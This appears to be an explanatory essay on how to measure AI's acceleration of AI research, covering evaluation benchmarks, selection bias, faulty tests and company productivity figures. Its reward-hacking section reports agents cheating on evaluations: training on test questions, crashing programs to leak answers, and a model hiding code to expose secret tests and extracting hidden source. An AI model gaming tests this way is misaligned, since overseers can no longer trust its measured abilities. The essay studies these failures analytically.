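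In the 2025 edition of the framework, a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Such an assistant carries out work that someone else has chosen, so a model can reach High without being able to run a research programme. The next threshold, "Critical", requires either an agent that surpasses human research scientists or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. Critical is therefore much closer to what people mean by recursive self-improvement.

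Mowshowitz describes the five tests behind the rating:

- Internal Research Debugging gives the model the code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments, 41 in all, and asks it to find the cause of each failure.
- KernelGen 1P asks for a kernel that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip and gives the same output.
- NanoGPT measures how far the model can reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy.
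- PostTrainBench Lite asks the model to improve an already-trained language model on a given task with a fixed amount of time and compute.
- MLE-Bench Revised has the model build a machine-learning system from competition data, then ranks its predictions against reference solutions.

OpenAI treats the first two as an initial stage and the other three as a secondary stage. All five have a known answer or a numerical score, and none requires the model to decide what is worth studying. That suits a threshold defined by the work of a good engineer. Mowshowitz calls the jump on NanoGPT huge. He doubts the five tests alone give a full picture but thinks they are good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model internally.

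The debugging test is probably the closest to a researcher's everyday work, but it has only 41 cases. If a model finds the cause of half of them, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so a small difference between two models may be due to chance. In every case, OpenAI also already knows the answer and has collected the relevant files.

Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. It is a single success that the company chose to publish, but it shows an agent diagnosing a real failure whose cause nobody had identified. Debugging suits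 agents because they can test a fix directly, in this case by checking whether the jobs still crash.

### Whole research projects

A complete project also includes steps that have no obvious score. Somebody has to pick a question, decide what evidence would answer it, notice when a result is too good to be true, and interpret the results. Repeating a published study avoids most of these steps because the paper already contains the expected result. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's findings using the paper's code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

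The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners, attempts the whole research process. It generates ideas, searches the literature, writes and runs the experiments, draws the figures, writes the paper and reviews it. *Nature* published a paper on the system in 2026. In the best-known trial, Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed.

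That paper passed a real review, but the standard was modest. Sakana noted that such workshops accept 60% to 70% of submissions, compared with 20% to 30% at the main conference, and judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. Its staff had also chosen those three from a larger set. The accepted paper described a training method that had not worked, which suited a workshop on disappointing results. Peer review is also a weak test of whether a finding is correct, because reviewers rarely run the code.

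Anthropic gave its agents a harder problem but an exact way to measure success. Future AI systems may produce work that people cannot judge, so researchers study whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. In the experiment, a weaker AI model plays the part of the human supervisor. The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

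(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

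Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. But agents are cheap enough per hour that a company can afford to spend 800 hours on many more problems with them than with researchers. Anthropic calls the work the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. The agents could choose their methods, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents could tell after every experiment whether they had made progress.

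Agents can also finish very large jobs when they have that kind of feedback. AI Central reports that the developer Theo Browne had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the TypeScript compiler in another programming language. The rewrite took two weeks, cost about $24,000 and produced 1.3 million lines of code. The new compiler passes all 181,711 tests carried over from the original, and Browne says he never read the code. An agent that can do this can work for longer than a typical machine-learning paper requires. It succeeded because it could run the tests at any time to see which parts were still wrong.

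Across these cases, agents do best where a score is quick and inexpensive to obtain and hard to dispute. A kernel's running time meets all these conditions, provided the correctness test is strict. The accuracy of a small language model after five minutes of training nearly meets them. Agents also did well on Anthropic's supervision project, which had a clear score that took longer to obtain. No such score exists for the quality of a whole research paper, and the AI Scientist has met only the standard of a workshop on that task. This gap may partly close if models get better at judging their own results. People can also narrow it by turning a vague question into a measurable one, as Anthropic's researchers did, though that is itself a substantial piece of research.

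### Do gains on small models carry over to large ones?

Getting a score quickly and with little compute usually requires a small model, but AI companies want to improve large ones. The evidence is mixed on whether gains on small models carry over to large ones.

| Project | Where the agents searched | Where people checked the gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A kernel used to train Gemini | Gemini's own training | 1% less training time |
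| Autoresearch | A language model with 12 layers | A model with 24 layers | The gains carried over and saved 11% |
| ASI-ARCH | Models with about 20 million parameters | Models with 340 million parameters | 105 designs beat existing ones |
| Anthropic's supervision project | Small models | Production-scale models | The result did not transfer cleanly |
| Anthropic's training-code task | The training code of a small model | No larger check reported | Not a measure of real training speed |

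The successful projects changed scale modestly or not at all. AlphaEvolve worked directly on the kernel that Google wanted to speed up. Autoresearch doubled the number of layers, but training the larger model still took only about two hours. ASI-ARCH's second round used models 17 times as large as the first, but they were still hundreds of times smaller than a model with 100 billion parameters. Only Anthropic's supervision project tried to move a method from small models to a company's full-size ones, and it lost at least some of its gains in doing so.

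An improvement can disappear at scale even if every measurement was correct. In an invented example, a new design has 5% less error than the old one at 20 million parameters. Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the old design's error by 0.80 and the new design's by 0.82. After k tenfold increases, the ratio of the new error to the old is

0.95 × (0.82 / 0.80)ᵏ.

At 340 million parameters, the new design is still about 2% better, so it would pass a second test like ASI-ARCH's. The advantage is gone at around 2 billion parameters, and at 200 billion the new design has about 5% more error than the old one.

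Careful researchers would notice that the advantage had shrunk from 5% to 2% and test a third size before going further. Agents can do this too if the scoring rule rewards gains that hold up as models grow, instead of the best result at one size. But such a score takes a lot of time and compute to measure. If training data grows in proportion to the model, the compute for one run grows with the square of the model's size. One run at 340 million parameters then takes as much compute as 289 runs at 20 million, and one at 2 billion takes as much as 10,000.

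## How can anyone tell that a successor is better?

Each round of the feedback loop uses a measurement to choose which changes to keep. If the measurement is wrong, the loop keeps changes that do nothing or do harm, and the next generation builds on them. Fast agents make thousands of these choices, so even a small bias in the measurement can add up.

### Selection by chance

Suppose a company tests its current model and 99 modified versions, all equally good, and each score contains a random error of about one point. The highest of the 100 scores will on average be 2.5 points too high. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses this case to show how much a loop can appear to improve a model without improving it. If the software tests the versions one after another, the second has a 1/2 chance of setting a new record, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. The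 sum 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 is about 4.2, so the log would show about four apparent improvements. With 1,000 modified versions, it would show six or seven, and the apparent gain would be about 3.2 points. Using more agents to test more versions therefore increases the apparent progress, even if none of their changes improve the model.

Testing the winner again on fresh tasks corrects this, because its luck on the old tasks doesn't carry over. On average, the winner and the original will then score the same. The new scores also contain errors, but a gain of 2.5 points will appear by luck only about once in 26 tries. The error is often smaller than in this example, because versions that answer the same questions share much of their luck.

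However, fresh tasks stop being fresh once an agent has seen how its changes scored on them, because it can then design the next change to suit those tasks. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a small loop in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies types of forest cover. The loop reused the same 2,000 test examples in every round, while the researchers held back another 50,000 that it never used. When the rule was to keep whatever scored best, the loop accepted about 13 changes per run, and 19% of them brought no real improvement. Under the worst rule they tried, that share was 20.7%.

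Their own rule accepted no false improvements in 30 runs. Under this rule, the agent learns only whether a change was accepted, never the score, and changes need stronger evidence as the search goes on. Only about three changes were accepted per run, yet the final program gained 7.02 percentage points, about the same as the 7.04 under the simple rule. The false improvements therefore did little harm to the result, but they would still have misled anyone who counted accepted changes as a sign of progress.

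The stricter rule needs a lot of test data. The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is roughly

√(2dL / n),

where n is the number of test tasks, d is the share of tasks on which the old and new versions get different results, and L grows with the number of rounds and accepted changes. If d is 10%, a loop that tries eight changes per round with 2,000 tasks can detect a gain of about 2.7 points in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it needs a gain of about 6 points. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tasks. Popular tests of AI agents have a few hundred tasks, and many useful changes bring gains of a fraction of a percent, so a careful company often cannot tell from such a test whether a single change helped.

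Chen, Zhu and Zheng also examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the resulting system on tasks that had not been used to select it. That figure is probably too high, because an AI assistant did the first reading of each study, and the share was 45% in a random sample that people also checked.

### Reward hacking

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will also keep any trick that raises the score. If each real improvement adds one point and exploiting a flaw in the scoring adds ten, an agent that exploits the flaw will appear to have made the best discovery of the run.

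*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review essay on self-improving agents, describes agents that trained on the test questions or handed in a model that somebody else had already tuned. One agent that couldn't solve its task wrote a program to crash on purpose so that the error messages would contain the answers. According to the essay, stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. A change can also pass its tests without any cheating and still be useless. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which one change after another passed, but the robot never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

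Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses about 230 tasks, and a model typically attempts each one eight times (METR, 2026). When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol exposed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

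METR then had to decide how to count these attempts. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, cheats on 12 and honestly solves four of the other eight. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those 12 tasks. For Sol, the choice changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
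|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model several months older, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the attempts in which it cheated removes most of the evidence about long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

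METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The loop itself can favor models that hide their cheating, because a company that discards every version it catches cheating keeps the honest versions and any whose cheating it missed.

### Faulty and exhausted tests

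A model can also fail a test despite giving a correct answer. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 after experts reviewed a larger set. A model receives the problem and the code, writes a repair, and passes if hidden tests accept it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, so a correct repair failed if it used any other name.

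That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the test had little room left to measure real progress.

A model could get past that limit by remembering the answers. The problems come from public software projects, which AI companies also use as training data. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of the original problems or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled a setting from the software's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't mention. So a successor might score higher because it learned more of the answers, even if it is no better at programming.

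OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score on the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, the top-scoring model must have been credited with solving at least a third of the broken tasks, since the sound ones can account for at most 70 of the 80 percentage points. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. An audit that looks only at failures, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly miss this fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

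Even a test with no faults stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it, and replacing it gets harder as the tasks get longer. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks in its suite that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. A wrong estimate shifts the measured horizon of every model that reaches that length. Timing people is slow because they have to do the whole task. Having three people each complete 20 tasks of one working month each would take about five years of skilled labour, some of it wasted if people give up or fail.

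### Inherited errors and traits

When an AI model grades its successor, it may reward its own mistakes. Suppose the grader gives long answers higher scores than they deserve. After many rounds, a successor is one point better but also much wordier, which adds another five points to its score, for a total gain of six. A second grader with 60% of the same bias would show a gain of four, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the successor has improved a lot.

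In general, according to Chen, Zhu and Zheng, the second grader overstates the successor's true gain by λb on average, where b is how much the successor has gained from the first grader's bias and λ is the share of that bias in the second grader. Fresh test questions don't help, because the bias is in the grading. Choosing a grader from another company may not help either. In one self-play study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model learned to produce wrong answers that its own grader accepted, and graders from other model families accepted them too.

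*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, treats self-evaluation as its own category because every other kind of self-improvement depends on it. The category contains 318 papers, 82% of them from 2026. The survey ranks ways of judging an output from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, running the code, AI graders, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Systems that use the more reliable methods have shown the strongest improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu noticed this pattern in the papers but did not measure it, and the papers don't cover work that companies keep private.

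One experiment in the survey shows how little a model gains from judging itself. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside information, the amount they changed fell by 55%, and the revisions mostly reworded what was already there. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress. Another study found that rewarding a model for its own confidence mainly reinforces its most confident mistakes.

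A model may pass on a trait to another model through training data that look harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this "subliminal learning", and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their experiments. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then train a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although it has never seen the teacher's instructions. The training data never mention an animal, so a filter that looks for unwanted words could not have caught this.

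The effect appears to be fragile, at least in small open models. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a method that saves computation by training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the model's own unchanged. The effect was strongest with a medium number of extra parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on whether the question came with the same standard introduction as the training data. The student's answers normally mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After the student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 50.4% with the introduction and 12.9% without it.

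These results make it less likely that a successor would pick up traits this way during ordinary full-scale training. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI doesn't say how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies there. Shared grading errors are the better-established problem for the feedback loop, since they need no hidden signal and grow as the loop rewards them.

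### What the remedies cost in time

A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but someone first has to state exactly what to prove, and nobody can write a formal statement that a new training recipe makes a more useful assistant. The Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change helps, has never been practical for this reason. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improvement systems, of which 31 improved against a target that a machine could check, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. The other 14 had no such target.

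Held-out tests, which play no part in training or selection, are quick to run because agents can attempt all the tasks at once. Writing the tests takes most of the time, and each use makes them a little less reliable. A company can make them last longer by testing only its final candidates and hiding the scores from the agents that propose changes. This slows the agents somewhat, since they learn less from each failure.

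Outside evaluators can catch errors that a company has reasons to overlook, but few such evaluators exist. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure some models late or not at all because its capacity is limited. It also depends on companies for access. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. If new models arrive faster, an evaluator of the same size will have to skip more of them or examine each one less closely.

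Human checks take the most labour. The audit of SWE-bench Verified required at least 828 reviews, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro required 1,430. OpenAI doesn't report how long each review took. If each took two hours, the second audit would have taken one engineer more than a year, or 50 engineers about a week and a half. AI can do part of this work. In the second audit, agents also examined the suspicious tasks, and the problems they identified overlapped with the engineers' judgements in 74% of cases. But the agents were more lenient, flagging 200 tasks as broken where the engineers flagged 249. The study of 90 self-improvement papers also used an AI assistant. When the assistant and a human reader disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases.

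Real-world trials can take longer than any of these. A company can run most of its checks at the same time and save the slow ones for new models rather than small changes. But if agents cut the rest of the work from months to weeks, a month of checking could become the longest part of each turn of the loop.

### Is the successor better at improving AI?

None of these checks shows whether the successor is better at producing the next model, which is what would strengthen the loop. Rising gains from one generation to the next don't show it either, because two models can have the same score even though one is much easier to improve. A research agent that happens to start from the easier one will look better than it is.

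Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend a swap test, in which the old and new research agents each try to improve the same starting model with the same budget. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed that their improvement method had itself got better, but only four ran this test. In one of the four, the original method improved a system by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2. Only 22% of the studies ran their whole loop more than once and tested the results each time, so many of the reported gains could come from a single lucky run.

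To run a full swap test, a frontier company would have to train two successors from the same starting point, one with the old model's help and one with the new model's, using twice as many chips. Smaller comparisons are more practical, such as Anthropic's task of speeding up a small model's training code. Newer Claude models do much better on that task than older ones, which is good evidence that they are better at that kind of engineering, but weaker evidence that they would shorten the time to the next frontier model. That time also depends on experiments that no one can run on a small scale.

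## How much has research sped up inside the AI companies?

An AI company can easily count how long its agents run and how much code they write. It is harder to measure how much of that work succeeds, and harder still to measure how much sooner the next model arrives because of it. Measures of results show smaller gains than measures of activity. Staff at Anthropic think AI makes them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

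### How much the agents do

OpenAI gave its first detailed account of the speedup in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. Until June, the agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this is 24.8 hours of running time spread over many agents, so it does not mean that one agent did three days of research in a day. The figure also counts running time equally whether or not the agent solves its problem.

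OpenAI updated its figures on 18 November in a second report, also called *Research acceleration*. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The August figure was 3.1 per working day, so comparing the two directly understates the growth. If people work five days a week, the October figure comes to about 8 per working day.

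The median researcher's daily use of agents also rose, from over $600 worth in mid-August to $2,400 worth in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI calculates these amounts from the prices it charges customers, so they aren't the company's actual costs. They would also rise if researchers switched to a more expensive model that did the same work.

OpenAI also reports that experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 were the highest since it began counting in January 2025. Use of Codex, its coding agent, grew over the same period, but the company's compute also grew a great deal. If, for example, each researcher now ran twice as many experiments on twice as many chips, the agents might have made this possible by writing the extra code, or the researchers might previously have been waiting for chips. Researchers who can set up an experiment in minutes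 will also run some that they would once have considered not worth the effort.

Lower demand for technical help at OpenAI is a more modest sign of saved time. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the requests have moved to. One team has also stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

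In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

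Google published an early figure of this kind in October 2024, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is now old, and it covers all of Google, where many programmers work on products unrelated to building AI models.

Faster coding alone can't explain an eightfold rise in code. A reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher who was giving his own opinion, considers engineers who spend half their time coding and half on other work that the code requires. Even if coding took no time, these engineers could produce only twice as much. To produce eight times as much, engineers would need to have spent at least 87.5% of their time coding. Either the other work has also sped up, or much of the new code needs less of it.

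Some of the new code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to the job for that long, so they didn't necessarily save four years of labour on the next model.

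### What researchers think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. In informal Slack polls by October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated a gain of around 12 times, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

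Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting to its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

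Even if an answer of 12 is accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, this happens if the tasks that are now 12 times as fast used to take about 55% of the time and everything else takes as long as before.

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was up to 40% of their team or 30% of the team's compute, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

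The answer about staff implies a rough speedup. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that would give up at most 40% of its people to keep its agents gets about 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as much done with agents as without them. If output grows more slowly than team size, the implied speedup is smaller. It is only about 1.23 times with the exponent λ at 0.4, a value that allows for heavy losses from parallel work. Both figures are far below 4 or 12. The question was hypothetical, though, and a team that has arranged its work around agents might lose more by giving them up than it gained by adopting them.

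In another OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a model from 2024. This suggests that agents are now more useful to these researchers than one such engineer, which is a large change in two years. The poll did not measure how much one more engineer speeds up a laboratory that already employs thousands of people.

### How often agents finish the job

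OpenAI estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 35% of launches of training runs and 25% of tasks involving code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for some broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

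Success rates matter to the pace of research because someone has to deal with the failures. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, while briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task. With a success rate of p, the person spends an average of

0.5 + 3(1 − p) hours.

| Success rate | Where OpenAI observed it | Human time per task | Speedup |
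|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 25% | Code for running finished models | 2.75 hours | 1.09 times |
| 46% | Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 79% | Monitoring training runs | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

In this example, agents saved very little time in March but nearly a third of the time by October. If briefing and checking took a full hour, delegating in March would have been slower than doing the task by hand. The real gain may be larger, because failed attempts often produce something useful and a researcher can run several agents at once.

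OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks, and never improve. If researchers first delegate equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is 52%. If they later delegate four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it rises to 68%. Changes in delegation can also make improvement look smaller than it is, since people tend to hand over harder work as they trust a model more.

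The September report also gave success rates, but they aren't directly comparable with the November figures because OpenAI changed its method in between. In September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November rates, according to TechRadar, cover tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, counting it as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, so we can't tell whose agents are better by comparing the two companies' success rates.

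### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the two levels that matter most at present, AL3 and AL4. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

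Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require an AI system to find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without a person's involvement.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Claude was therefore judging its own importance to the company. If it tends to describe a task as AI-led whenever an AI system wrote most of the text or code, the index will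 be too high, and the separate Claude model may well make the same mistake.

The sharp line between levels can also exaggerate a change. If Claude's share of many similar tasks grows from just below the line for "leads" to just above it, the index jumps even though little has changed in practice. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to ignore, but extrapolating it to predict the month of full automation would be a mistake.

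The index also measures the share of tasks that Claude leads, not the speed of the work. If every task originally took the same amount of human time, and the 26% that Claude leads now take none, the total falls by 26%, which makes the work about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes some time, so the gain from these tasks would be smaller. AI also speeds up tasks that people still direct closely, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

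### Are the models improving faster?

If AI were speeding up research as a whole, new models should improve faster than before. The usual yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This lets Epoch place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

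On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but this is weak evidence of an acceleration because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Even a steady 14 points a year is fast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the length of benchmark tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At 14 points a year, that length doubles about every 4.3 months.

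Anthropic's account changed over the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

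METR then studied Anthropic from inside, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

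METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The pace of research rose by 90%, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which is less than double. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on which models it includes. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR got the higher figure by adding newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz argues that without those models, one could still describe the record as a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says that last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores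 were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

A slow starting period would also inflate the result, and METR acknowledges this possibility. For example, if a company that normally gains 13 points a year slowed to 10 and then rose to 19, its new pace would be 1.9 times its slow pace but only about 1.5 times its normal one.

People also disagree about what caused the acceleration. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's came from catching up with the leading companies, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, but a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data, so Imas and Garicano could still be partly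 right. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

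OpenAI has proposed another measure of results, log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pre-training. It is the average of the error, −log p, that pre-training reduces. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and differed mainly because of training after that stage. The figures have improved a great deal since GPT-5.3. This supports the view that progress at OpenAI has recently sped up, but larger training runs and better ideas both lower log-perplexity, so it can't isolate what AI contributed to the research.

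### Do benchmark gains carry over to a company's own work?

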